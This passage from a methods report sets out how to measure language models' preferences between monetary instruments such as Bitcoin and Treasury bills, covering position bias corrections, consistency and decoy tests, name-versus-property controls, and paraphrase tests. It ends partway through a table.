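Position bias differs in direction between models. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that, with four options, the ChatGPT and Llama models and Gemini 1.5 Flash picked the first option most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the last. A researcher therefore can't apply the same correction to every model, or assume that averaging over models cancels out the biases.

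The remedy for a two-option question is mirrored presentation, which means asking it again with the options swapped. Buchanan and Foster then compute

corrected gap = ½ × (log-odds of A over B in the first order − log-odds of A over B in the mirrored order)

Suppose instrument X is option A in the first order and the gap is +1.4, so X gets 80% of the choices. In the mirrored order, X is option B and the gap is +0.6. The model still favors A, but A is now the other instrument, so X's share drops to 35%. The corrected gap is half of 1.4 − 0.6, or 0.4, which corresponds to a 60% preference for X. The position premium, the advantage either instrument gets from being option A, is half of 1.4 + 0.6, or 1.0.

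Simpler methods can mislead. A researcher who records only the more likely letter would see A both times and conclude that the model has no preference. Averaging the two percentages gives 58%, which is close, but a larger premium moves the average towards 50%. With the same corrected gap of 0.4 and a premium of 3, the average would be 52%.

The correction assumes that the premium is the same in both orders of a pair, but it still works if the premium varies between pairs, as it does in practice. For Qwen 3 8B, the average premium was about +0.3 on one set of portfolio menus and −1.0 on another. Mirroring every question is therefore safer than estimating the premium once and subtracting it everywhere.

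Position matters most when the options are close. Buchanan and Foster counted how often seven open-weight models picked the same slot in both orders, meaning that position alone decided the answer. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had a higher return and lower risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where the higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% where the model found the two portfolios about equally attractive. Choosing between Bitcoin and Treasury bills also means weighing return against risk, so position bias is a concern in studies of money. Asking for reasons first didn't reliably help, since the premium grew in all four models that Buchanan and Foster tested this way.

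A model can prefer option A because of its letter or because it comes first in the list. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four positions but kept the letters in order, so, as it notes, it can't separate the two causes. Some evidence points to the letters. In a study reviewed in *GYROval*, removing them made GPT-3.5's accuracy vary less with the position of the correct answer, lowering a measure of that variation from 5.5 to 1.0. However, Buchanan and Foster replaced A and B with random labels and found no meaningful difference.

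Mirroring removes the effects of position and letter together, because the option that moves to first place also takes the letter A. To measure the two effects separately, a researcher needs four presentations, with X first or second and labelled A or B in each position. The corrected gap is the average log-odds of X over the other option across all four. The effect of position is half the difference between the average with X first and the average with X second. The same calculation, comparing X labelled A with X labelled B, gives the effect of the letter.

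### Longer lists

Wu's list of eight instruments has 40,320 possible orders, but a researcher can use just eight by rotating the list, moving the first entry to the end each time until every instrument has been in every place once. Rotation is better for a study with a few questions. Randomising the order suits one with hundreds. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes an experiment with shopping agents that shuffled eight products on a page in 500 scenarios per product category, and also varied prices, ratings and "sponsored" tags at random. This made it possible to estimate the effect of position separately from the effect of price.

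In *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, Park and Lee (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on 12 sets of multiple-choice questions and showed why a single bias score can mislead. When every option appears equally often in every position, the unevenness of the letters chosen exactly equals the flip rate multiplied by the positional skew. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order, and the positional skew measures how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the letters.

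Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions in both orders. On 70 it picks the same option both times, so it answers A once and B once. On 24 it answers A both times, and on 6 it answers B both times. It therefore answers A 118 times out of 200, or 59%. If the 30 order-dependent questions had split 15 and 15, it would have answered A 50% of the time and looked unbiased, even though the order still decided its answers to 30% of the questions. A study of money should therefore report how often the chosen instrument changes when the order is reversed, as well as how often the model picks each letter.

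The standard remedies affect different parts of the problem. One is to estimate how much a model favours each letter and divide that preference out. In Ok and colleagues' tests, moving every correct answer to one letter changed accuracy by 16.7 percentage points. A version of this remedy reduced the change to 9.6 points, but about as many answers as before still depended on the order of the options. Another remedy is to ask each question twice, with the options in one order and then in reverse, and multiply each option's two probabilities. This reduced the change in accuracy to 8.2 points and the number of order-dependent answers by about a third.

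With two options, multiplying each option's probabilities from the two orders always picks the same winner as the mirrored correction. In the example above, X's product is 0.80 × 0.35, or 0.28, and the other instrument's is 0.20 × 0.65, or 0.13. With four options, reversing the order only swaps A with D and B with C, so it can't remove a bias toward the outer options over the inner ones. Averaging each option's log-probability over all four rotations of the order removes any advantage that depends only on position or letter.

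A stable answer isn't necessarily a good one. Multiplying the probabilities raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised the share of questions on which a model stuck to a wrong answer by 6.2 points. Nobody would notice this effect on questions about money, because they have no answer key.

On a limited budget, it is better to run the options in different orders than to repeat one order, because repeats can't reveal the bias that order introduces. *GYROval* reviews a comparison at equal cost in which GPT-4 reached 62.5% agreement with different orders and 60.9% with one repeated order, which is a small difference.

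### Buchanan and Foster's six tests

In June 2026, Buchanan and Foster tested twelve models: seven open-weight ones from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, and five commercial ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The portfolios had expected returns from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. They had no names, so the models' choices could not be influenced by a familiar name, which a study of Bitcoin has to control for separately.

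Six tests check whether the choices behave like preferences. Each produces an index from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect result.

| Test | What a consistent chooser does | Model averages |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Picks one of the listed letters | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Treats two identical portfolios equally | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Favours a portfolio with higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
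| Continuity | Passes through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves from worse than another to better | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Prefers A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one joins | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The scores for monotonicity, continuity and transitivity are pass rates. A model passes a monotonicity test if the better portfolio has the higher probability after the position correction, however narrow the margin. No model failed a monotonicity test. Four models passed every transitivity test, and Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity pass rate.

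The reflexivity index is 1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B)), so a split of 50 to 50 scores 1, a split of 75 to 25 scores 0.5, and a split of 95 to 5 scores 0.1. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, meaning they nearly always chose the same letter when both options were the same portfolio. Position also decided 14% of the trade-offs by Buchanan and Foster's own count, which conflicts with their claim that position bias appears only between identical portfolios. They argue that the bias has no economic consequence because the saver gets the same portfolio either way, which is true when the portfolios are identical but not in these trade-offs.

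The independence index is 2 / (1 + exp(|D|)), where D is the change in the log-odds between the original two portfolios after adding an option that nobody should want. Scores range from a best of 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B, whose odds changed by a factor of about 1.2, to a worst of 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B, whose odds changed by a factor of about 15.

Buchanan and Foster still speak of measurable preferences because the ranking of portfolios was much more stable than the strength of preference, and a change in strength affects the choice itself only when two portfolios are nearly tied. They also found that a simple formula described the choices well. It gives each portfolio the value

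V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation (both in percent) and β measures aversion to risk. For the open-weight models, the formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the corrected gaps. It fitted the commercial models' sampled choices less closely.

The models' aversion to risk varied nearly fourfold, with β ranging from 0.003 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. This difference can change which investment a model should choose. Suppose one portfolio has a 6% return and a 10% standard deviation, and another has 14% and 30%. Qwen should take the riskier portfolio, because its β gives them values of 5.6 and 10.7, while Ministral should take the safer one, because its β gives them values of 4.5 and 1.5. A saver's portfolio would therefore depend on which model chose it.

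The exact amounts are less certain than they appear. When Buchanan and Foster put the same numbers in a compact table, Ministral's β dropped from 0.011 to 0.004 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.009 to 0.0002. Ministral went from the most risk-averse of the seven open-weight models to the middle of the group. These models avoided risk in every wording, but their ranking by risk aversion changed with the wording.

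As a final check, Buchanan and Foster trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045. Their method recovered 0.00009 and 0.0046 from portfolio pairs that the models had not seen in training, which is good evidence that it measures what it is meant to measure. Both models also passed most of the consistency tests with high scores, even though training had put these preferences into them. Consistent choices about money would therefore show that a model has a stable leaning, but not that it reached that leaning by reasoning.

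### What an added option does to the odds

A decoy test adds an option that should not matter and checks whether the odds between the original two change. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example from a survey question about the importance of family. A model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important" when "not at all important" is on the list, but 75% and 15% when it is not. Removing the option lowers the odds from 12:1 to 5:1, even though the model hardly ever chose it.

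*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports the largest test of this effect. The researchers made 299,463 calls to Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Jev sorted banking queries, other requests and news stories by topic. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance, and repeated the calls so they could subtract random variation.

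In Jev, every type of added option shifted the odds between the correct answer and its strongest rival. On the two main datasets, the odds typically changed by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7 (a log-odds shift of 0.20 to 0.52). Even an option that received at most 0.1% of the probability had an effect. With 255 options, the typical change reached a factor of about 2.8 (a log-odds shift of about 1.0). The odds were less stable in a small open-weight model that read the whole list in its prompt, as models do in most studies of preferences. A single added option typically changed that model's odds by a factor of two to three.

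Rajput and colleagues also added near-copies of existing options, much as a list of currencies might have several entries for dollars. In Jev, a paraphrase of the wrong answer took nearly all its probability from the original wording. The correct answer's probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas it would have fallen to about 49% if each option had a fixed score. The small open-weight model came closer to the fixed-score prediction, so researchers have to test how the model they are studying treats similar entries.

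Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option almost removed the effect, but Jev then picked the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. In a study of monetary preferences, a researcher could check the main result by asking "Would you hold this?" about each instrument, though a model might answer yes to several.

The size of the effect may differ for choices about money, because these tasks had correct answers and those choices don't. Its direction can also depend on the decoy. Marketing research on people has found that a clearly worse version of a product can make the better version more attractive. Jev showed the opposite effect, in which an option that resembled the wrong answer took probability from that answer.

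### What a single letter leaves out

Buchanan and Foster used models that don't reason before replying. They describe the one-token answer as a model's default preference before reasoning, and leave open whether it survives longer deliberation. The models in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's study wrote free-text replies with reasons. The two methods measure different things, so a disagreement between such studies wouldn't show that either was wrong.

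The first letter can differ from the answer the model goes on to write. According to the review in *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026), this happens more often in models that are worse at following instructions, and written answers change less when the options are reordered. *My Answer is C* (2024) measured a mismatch rate of 51.4% for Llama 2 7B Chat. That model is now very old, so the figure is a reason to check newer models rather than an estimate for them. A researcher can check a model by having it write full replies to a sample of the questions and comparing the choices in those replies with the first letters.

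Some results stay the same when the format changes. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters who chose one of three ways of handling their emotions. Conscientious characters showed genuine feelings less often, and the same pattern appeared when the model rated each way from 1 to 5. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), however, models simulated people answering a survey about retirement, and their answers depended on the format. The answers bunched around a few values when the prompt listed 0, 10, 20 and so on, and spread out when the models could give any number up to 100. Asking a model what percentage of its savings it would put in Bitcoin will probably lead to the same problem.

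A forced choice also hides indifference. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models which of two values mattered more, with "equal preference" and "depends" as possible answers. The models gave these neutral answers in 48.2% to 100% of cases. The paper then compared each model's ranking of values with the ranking implied by its forced choices in moral dilemmas. (It calls these choices revealed preferences, but they too are answers to prompts.) For Llama 3.1 405B, allowing neutral answers in the value comparisons raised the correlation between the two rankings from about 0.2 to 0.7. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

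These results suggest that some forced preferences are real but many are too weak to mean much. If a model picks Bitcoin in 60% of forced choices but answers "depends" whenever that option is offered, both facts belong in the report.

Finally, models don't always choose as consistently as they did between portfolios. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models questions that psychologists had designed to expose human biases. In one pair, the first question gives a person $1,000 and a choice between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. The second gives the person $2,000 and a choice between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. The possible final amounts are the same in both, but most people take the sure amount in the first and gamble in the second. Claude 3 Opus answered four of six such preference questions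 as most people do, while the older Claude 2 did so on one.

Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback makes larger models more human-like in this respect. Models may also have read these famous questions along with people's usual answers. They could likewise be repeating text from their training data when they answer questions about Bitcoin and gold.

### A minimum protocol

For one pair of instruments and one commercial model, the tests below need 18 different prompts. At 50 answers each, that is 900 calls.

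1. Ask the question in both orders and compute the corrected gap. With 20 answers per order, the standard error of the 0.4 gap in the worked example would be about 0.37, too large to distinguish it from zero. With 100 per order it would be about 0.16.

2. Rotate the labels within each order, so that each instrument is A and B equally often in each place. This makes four prompts, and 50 answers to each give the 100 per order. For longer lists, rotate the whole list and report how often the chosen instrument changes.

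3. Run an identical-options test. List Bitcoin twice with the same description, then do the same with the Treasury bill. Any consistent departure from an even split comes from the format. If the resulting premium is larger than the corrected gap between the two instruments, a single answer to the main question mostly reflects position.

4. Run a decoy test on each side. Add a Treasury bill that is identical except for an annual fee, and separately a holding of Bitcoin with such a fee, using all six orders of the three options each time. Then compare the odds between the original two with those from the first step. If they change enough to reverse the leader, the study shouldn't report a general preference for either instrument.

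5. Count every reply that doesn't choose a listed option, separately for each model and prompt, and publish the count beside the shares. Separate refusals from formatting errors, because a model that writes a stray symbol before its letter hasn't declined to answer. For open-weight models, report the probability outside the listed letters as well.

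## Controls that separate an asset's name from its properties

A model may still favour Bitcoin after the researcher has balanced the order and labels of the options. It could be responding to the name "Bitcoin" or to Bitcoin's properties. To find out which, the researcher lists each instrument's properties in the prompt, then changes the names and the properties separately.

### Four controls, in the order to add them

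The baseline prompt gives each instrument's real name and its attribute profile. The first control replaces the names with "Instrument 1", "Instrument 2" and so on, numbered at random in each run. If the model's choice stays the same, it didn't depend on the name. If the preference weakens, the model is more likely to have been repeating its training data. However, a model can also use the name to recall true facts that the profile may omit, such as how sharply Bitcoin's price moves, and a model that reasoned from those facts would change its answer too.

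Next comes the profile swap between Bitcoin and a US Treasury bill, which shows whether the choice follows the properties or stays with the name. Let g be the log-odds of choosing Bitcoin over the bill, corrected for position. The pull of the properties (D) and the pull of the names (N) are then

D = ½ × (g with true profiles − g with swapped profiles)

N = ½ × (g with true profiles + g with swapped profiles)

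If g is −1.2 with true profiles and +0.6 with swapped ones, the effect of the properties (D) is −0.9 and the effect of the name (N) is −0.3. Both count against Bitcoin, the properties three times as much as the name. The formulas assume that the names don't change how much weight the model gives the properties.

The third control gives Bitcoin's profile an invented name that, unlike "Instrument 5", looks like the name of a real product. If the model chooses the renamed asset as often as it chooses Bitcoin, the choice doesn't require the word "Bitcoin". If the model chooses it less often, the model may avoid unfamiliar names in general, so the researcher should also try an invented name for the Treasury bill.

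Invented names need checking, because a model may already associate them with something. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, tested how three models recommend skincare products, using fictional brands for comparison. They had a model generate 30 names for each type of product and removed any with more than 100 Google results. They then asked all three models about the remaining names and dropped those that prompted specific product knowledge.

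Finally, the researcher gives two real names the same profile. If the model still prefers the same instrument whichever is listed first, the preference must come from the name or from facts the model associates with it, since the listed properties are identical.

The identical-profile control can detect even a weak preference for a name. When Chu and Hou offered one well-known brand and nine fictional ones with identical specifications, the models recommended the well-known brand in all 670 valid trials. But in pairs where the fictional brand had better specifications, they chose the well-known one only 1.7% to 4.6% of the time. A name can therefore decide the choice whenever options are otherwise equal, yet rarely outweigh better specifications. A researcher who ran only the identical-profile control would overestimate the name's importance, while one who compared only very unequal options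 could miss its effect.

None of the four controls changes the role and criteria in the prompt or compares a model before and after post-training, so they can't isolate the influence of either.

### Wu's experiment with nine models

In May 2026, Wu of the University of Cambridge published an experiment that applied these controls to nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model ranked eight instruments "from most to least reliable as money". Each profile consisted of eight yes-or-no properties: legal tender, government backing, high liquidity, a history of more than 50 years, no counterparty, fixed or scarce supply, decentralisation, and interest or other yield.

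Each model ranked the instruments ten times in each of five conditions, the last of which used the invented name "Bitstone". Wu ran the experiment twice, at temperature 0 and with the list in random order. Of 900 requests, 833 returned a usable ranking. The table averages the nine models' mean ranks from the second run; a rank of 1 is the most reliable.

| Condition | Bitcoin | Treasury bill |
|---|---|---|
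| Real names, true profiles | 4.95 | 3.21 |
| Anonymous, true profiles | 5.36 | 3.12 |
| Real names, swapped profiles | 4.47 | 5.27 |
| Anonymous, swapped profiles | 3.22 | 5.15 |
| "Bitstone" with Bitcoin's profile | 5.45 | 2.92 |

Removing the names changed Bitcoin's rank by less than one place in every model. Wu reports no consistent direction for the change, although Bitcoin ranked slightly lower without its name in seven of the nine models. Giving Bitcoin the Treasury bill's profile improved its rank by up to two places. Bitstone ranked about half a place below Bitcoin and almost level with the unnamed Bitcoin. Wu concludes that the ranking depends on the properties and that the name contributes little.

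The anonymous conditions show how noisy these ranks are. Without names, swapping two profiles only changes which numbered instrument has which profile, so both prompts contain the same eight profiles. The Treasury profile's average rank barely changed, from 3.12 to 3.22. But within individual models, the rank of Bitcoin's profile changed by about half a place on average, and by 1.8 places in Gemma 3 27B. Removing Bitcoin's name also moved its rank by about half a place on average, so an effect of that size in a single model could be noise.

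With swapped profiles, however, the name matters more than Wu's conclusion suggests. The Treasury profile improved Bitcoin's average rank by 2.1 places when the models couldn't see Bitcoin's name, but by only 0.5 when they could. The Treasury bill fell about two places whether or not they could see its name. The models responded fully to worse properties for the Treasury bill but only partly to better ones for Bitcoin. This result also violates the assumption behind the formulas for D and N.

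Two models ranked Bitcoin lower after it received the Treasury profile, probably for different reasons. Claude Opus 4.7 moved it from 2.6 to 4.0, as expected given that it preferred Bitcoin's profile to the Treasury profile when both were anonymous. Gemma 3 27B ranked the Treasury profile 3.1 without a name and 7.6 under the name Bitcoin, a difference that its preferences about the properties can't explain.

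Wu's list also includes an identical-profile control, because bank deposits and Treasury bills have the same eight answers. Deposits ranked 0.6 places higher than bills with the real names and 0.2 places higher without them. This small difference may arise because the list omits the fact that people can pay directly from a bank account but not with a Treasury bill. In a separate test on Gemma 3 27B, Wu gave two anonymous instruments the same profile and found a corrected preference of exactly zero. That result was inevitable, because swapping two identical descriptions produces the same prompt, so the test checks only the calculation.

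### When the prompt contradicts what the model has learned

In a profile swap, a model must assume that Bitcoin has government backing and a history of more than 50 years. Researchers have used similar tasks to separate reasoning from recitation. They keep the task but change a rule that almost always holds in the training data, for example by asking for sums in base 9 instead of base 10. To succeed, a model must adapt the method instead of reciting familiar answers.

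In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), a different group from the Cambridge study's, tested GPT-4 on altered versions of 11 tasks. It could often do them but was consistently worse at them than at the originals. Such results were disputed from early on. Critics had argued that models failed at letter puzzles when the alphabet was scrambled. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* with evidence that models could solve those puzzles too.

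Models newer than GPT-4 handle unfamiliar versions of a problem better. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) tested models on puzzles about what different people know, and varied how familiar the story was separately from how hard the inference was. Changing the story lowered performance much less than earlier work had suggested. The models still struggled when people in the puzzle had different information and a familiar solution no longer worked. Gabay and colleagues argue that memorisation is an extreme case of matching a problem to a known pattern. A model might similarly match "long-term savings without a bank" to Bitcoin without repeating any particular text.

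*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent parallel to removing names. The team wrote 12 questions about each of 100 Wikipedia article introductions. They then made ten versions of every article with invented people, places, dates and numbers, while keeping the relationships between them. For example, if three figures added up to a total in the original, their replacements did too.

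All nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the invented versions of reasoning questions whose answers had changed. But only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers to these questions matched the real article, so familiar names helped the models reason about the text. More reasoning didn't remove the gap. For GPT-OSS 20B, the gap over all questions was 3.1 points at the lowest effort setting and 4.4 at the highest. If a model's choices of money become less consistent without names, the cause may therefore be that unfamiliar descriptions are harder to work with.

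Tighidet and colleagues also replaced only some of the names and numbers with invented ones. Accuracy fell as the share they replaced rose towards half, then partly recovered when they had replaced them all. The difficulty of mixing familiar names with false facts may help explain why the models in Wu's experiment gave Bitcoin only partial credit for its new properties.

An answer that ignores the altered facts doesn't prove memorisation either. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) deleted or changed examples in 53 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. Some of the models' answers could not have followed from the changed text. They might have come from memory of the published solution, patterns in better-known languages, or both, and the study doesn't separate these causes.

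In a swap involving Bitcoin, a model may also treat the new properties as false. The prompt should therefore state that the listed properties hold in this scenario, even where they differ from the real world. After the choice, the researcher can ask the model to repeat each instrument's properties, and can report the runs with errors separately. If the model repeats the properties correctly and still chooses by name, there is stronger evidence that the name affects its choice.

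### Whether hiding the name hides the asset

A model can still identify an asset from an anonymous profile, and in Wu's list only Bitcoin is both decentralised and fixed in supply. If the models recognised it, the small effect of removing the name would be evidence of recognition rather than reasoning. Bitstone has the same problem, and its name makes recognition more likely because it begins like Bitcoin's.

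Finance researchers have faced this problem when using a model to predict share prices from old news, because its training data may include what happened next. *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* (2023) removed company names and other identifying details from the news and separated two effects of a name. Hindsight makes a model's past predictions look better than they should, while distraction occurs when general knowledge about the company interferes with reading the news. In GPT-3.5, distraction hurt predictions more than hindsight helped them. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) exchanged names of the same type between texts instead of removing them, much as a profile swap does.

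Recent models can often identify a company despite this kind of masking. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) removed names, dates and price movements from news about large US companies, then asked models to identify the company from four candidates of similar size in the same sector. The commercial models were right in 62% to 74% of 400 cases. Choosing by how much news each company usually receives would have been right in 28%, so these models clearly recognised many of the companies. An open-weight model was right in only 32%.

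How often a model can identify a masked asset depends largely on what remains in the text and how hard the test is. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) tested ten models on masked stock-market data. The best model included the right stock among its five guesses in only 10.2% of cases, which was close to chance. This result isn't directly comparable with the one from the four-choice test, because picking one company from four is much easier than recalling one from a whole market.

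A model may recognise an anonymised asset without the name affecting its answer. When Dehkordi and colleagues restored the hidden names for one of the commercial models, its predictions didn't improve. To test whether a model recognises a monetary instrument, a researcher can show it one anonymous profile in a separate session and ask which of four real instruments the profile describes. The alternatives should be similar enough, such as other cryptocurrencies and gold, that the model can't find the answer by elimination. If the model usually recognises Bitcoin, the anonymous condition only shows that the choice doesn't depend on the literal word. Wu's work is consistent with this, since amplifying an internal feature tied to Bitcoin moved Gemma 3 27B towards an anonymous instrument with Bitcoin-like properties.

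Stronger masking can remove information that matters to the model's judgment. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) points out that the same announcement can be a bad sign for a retailer near bankruptcy and a good one for a profitable technology company. A researcher could disguise Bitcoin better by leaving out its fixed supply, but the model would then be judging a different instrument.

### Properties the model recalls, and properties that come together

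Even if the models didn't recognise Bitcoin, Wu's result would apply only to prompts that list the properties. Names may matter much more in BPI's study, where the models had to recall both the instruments and their properties. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) compared the brands that models recommend with several measures of public attention. The best predictor of a brand's prominence was how often people searched for it on Google, followed by how much they discussed it online. When the prompt described a customer's needs, the models could recommend brands they had left out before, so they had information about those brands but hadn't recalled it for the general question.

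A researcher can test the effect of recall in two steps. First, the model writes its own profile of each instrument, and the researcher checks the facts. Then a fresh session receives the same profiles without the names. If the preference for Bitcoin disappears, the name was influencing the choice beyond the properties the model had recalled. If the preference remains, those properties can be enough to explain it, but the model may have recalled a selection that favors Bitcoin. The researcher can check for this by comparing the profiles with a fixed list of advantages and disadvantages.

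Wu's experiment also didn't vary the properties one at a time. The only swap, between Bitcoin and the Treasury bill, changed six of the eight at once (government backing, liquidity, history, yield, supply and decentralisation), so it can't show which of the six mattered. Comparing all the instruments doesn't solve this, because deposits and Treasury bills share a profile. That leaves seven different profiles, too few to determine eight separate weights. Wu therefore describes the estimated effects of single properties as associations.

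The coding also involves judgment. Wu marked Bitcoin as having a counterparty because people commonly keep it on exchanges. Someone who holds their own Bitcoin would disagree, and models in BPI's study gave the absence of a counterparty as a reason for choosing it. The list also leaves out volatility, the most obvious argument against Bitcoin as savings. These choices could have moved Bitcoin's rank in either direction.

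Invented instruments with new combinations of properties would make it harder for a model to recognise a real asset from its description, and would help separate the effects of properties that usually occur together. A model might see one instrument with government backing, a fixed supply and no yield, then another that is decentralised, pays interest and has a long history. Eight yes-or-no properties allow 256 combinations, but a balanced set of 16 is enough to estimate the weight the model gives each property, even if some pairs of properties affect each other. The researcher can then attach real names to these profiles at random and measure how much each name changes the model's preference. Some combinations will be implausible, and it's better to leave out the impossible ones and use a few more of the others.

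The weight a model gives each property may also be a learned opinion. In Wu's experiment, legal tender status was associated with a better rank and fixed supply with a worse one, whereas BPI's models cited fixed supply as an advantage for savings. Both sets of models may have applied the properties sensibly to different questions, an explanation that Wu's comparison of frames supports. Or they may have repeated what people usually write about "reliable money" and about savings. Profile swaps can't settle this, because they show that a property affects the choice but not whether the model gives it the right weight.

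### A test with a right answer

To judge the weight, the researcher needs a question where arithmetic determines the correct weight. Suppose someone can pay with instrument P, which costs a flat 0.30, or instrument Q, which costs 2% of the amount. Q is cheaper for payments below 15, and P is cheaper above that. The prompt should state that both are equally fast and safe, that the recipient accepts both, that neither changes in value during the payment, and that the payer wants only the lowest cost. Otherwise a model could have good reasons other than cost to prefer one of them.

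Now the researcher calls Q "Bitcoin" and gives P another name. If the model keeps choosing Q up to a payment of 25, it accepts a cost of 0.50 instead of 0.30. The name is therefore worth 0.20 to the model. In log-odds, the choice is

log-odds(Q over P) = k(0.30 − 0.02x) + n

where x is the payment, k is the model's sensitivity to cost and n is the pull of the name. The model switches where the log-odds are zero, at x = 15 + 50n/k, and the name is worth n/k.

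The table shows how often three imaginary models would choose Q. One only calculates (k = 20, n = 0), one only echoes (k = 0, n = 3), and one does both (k = 20, n = 4).

| Payment | Cost of P | Cost of Q | Calculates | Echoes | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 98% | 95% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 88% | 95% | 100% |
| 15 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% | 95% | 98% |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 12% | 95% | 88% |
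| 25 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 2% | 95% | 50% |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0% | 95% | 12% |
| 35 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0% | 95% | 2% |

The model that only calculates and the model that both calculates and echoes have curves of the same shape, but the second curve is shifted 10 units to the right. The model that only echoes has a flat curve. All three usually choose Q at a payment of 10, so a single question at that amount would hardly distinguish them.

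The researcher should then exchange the names, so that P is "Bitcoin". The model that both does the arithmetic and favours the name now switches at 5 instead of 25, because it will pay 0.20 more to use P. The midpoint of the two switching points is 15, the correct answer, which shows that the model does the arithmetic properly and adds the same amount for the name each time. If it switched at 25 and 15 instead, the midpoint would be 20, and the name would be worth 0.10 to the model. The model would also be favouring or misjudging percentage fees by 0.10.

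Chu and Hou measured the value of a brand name in a similar way by gradually improving the fictional product. Its chance of winning reached 50% when its rating was about 0.075 stars higher or its price 7.3% lower. These figures assume a straight line between the results for equal products and for the smallest advantage tested, so the advantage actually needed could be smaller. They are also averages across models that differed widely. With the smallest rating advantage, the fictional brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o mini but only 22% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

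Recent models will probably get the payment question right almost every time, with a sharp switch at 15. That would show the name can't override simple arithmetic, but the name could still matter when some properties favor one asset and others favor another. In Chu and Hou's tests, products with very good or very bad specifications ranked about the same whatever their brand. With middling specifications, the well-known brand ranked 1.5 out of 10 on average and the fictional ones 5.6. Choosing a form of savings is more like the middling case.

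The switching-point method still works for questions with no right answer if the researcher uses unnamed assets as the baseline. Suppose a model chooses between an asset with a fixed supply and a government bond whose yield rises from one question to the next. It switches to the bond at a yield of 3% when neither has a name, but at 4% when the asset is called Bitcoin. The name has raised the yield at which the model switches by one percentage point. Part of that increase may come from facts about Bitcoin that the description omits, so the researcher should repeat the test with an invented name and with another real one, such as Ethereum.

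## Varying the wording and varying the facts

If a model's answer follows from the facts of a case, it should stay the same when only the wording changes and change when the facts call for a different answer. Testing this takes both paraphrases and material variations. A paraphrase rewords the scenario without changing the facts. A material variation changes a fact that should affect the choice, such as how soon the saver needs the money. A model that recommends Bitcoin to everyone would pass a test that used only paraphrases.

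### Two scores

Consistency is the share of paraphrase pairs that get the same answer. Suppose a model answers five wordings of a savings scenario and picks Bitcoin four times and gold once. Five wordings make ten pairs, and both answers are Bitcoin in six of them, so consistency is 0.6.

Random variation also lowers this score. A model that picks Bitcoin 70% of the time and gold 30%, whatever the wording, gives the same answer in only 58% of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²). The researcher should therefore also repeat one wording several times. The wording accounts only for the difference between agreement across repeats and agreement across paraphrases.

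Responsiveness is the share of material variations that move the answer the right way. The researcher has to write down the right direction before running any model. For a scenario about saving for five years, these changes have fairly clear directions:

| Change to the scenario | Expected movement |
|---|---|
| The saver needs all the money in three months | Away from Bitcoin, shares and property |
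| The saver owes a fixed sum in dollars at the end | Towards dollar instruments |
| The government has restricted bank withdrawals | Away from local bank deposits |
| The saver can't store a private key securely | Away from Bitcoin held directly |
| No issuer can freeze the stablecoin on offer | Towards stablecoins |

The last row tests an explanation from Jeff Park, chief investment officer of the crypto asset manager Bitwise, quoted in Digital Today's *AI's financial preferences are tilting toward digital currencies*. He suggested that models may prefer Bitcoin for saving because it carries no risk of an account freeze. If he is right, models should choose stablecoins for saving more often when the prompt removes that risk from them. Extending the horizon to 20 years would be a poor test because it gives Bitcoin more time both to recover from a fall and to fail.

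A model that chooses between two options at random will move the right way in a quarter of cases and the wrong way in another quarter, so subtracting wrong moves from right ones brings its score to zero. A model that already chooses Treasury bills can't switch to them, so it helps to include changes to the facts in both directions. Where probabilities are available, it also helps to count a rise from 60% to 85% as a move, even though the leading answer is the same.

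| Consistency | Responsiveness | Likely reading | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The answer follows the facts | A learned match between types of case and instruments |
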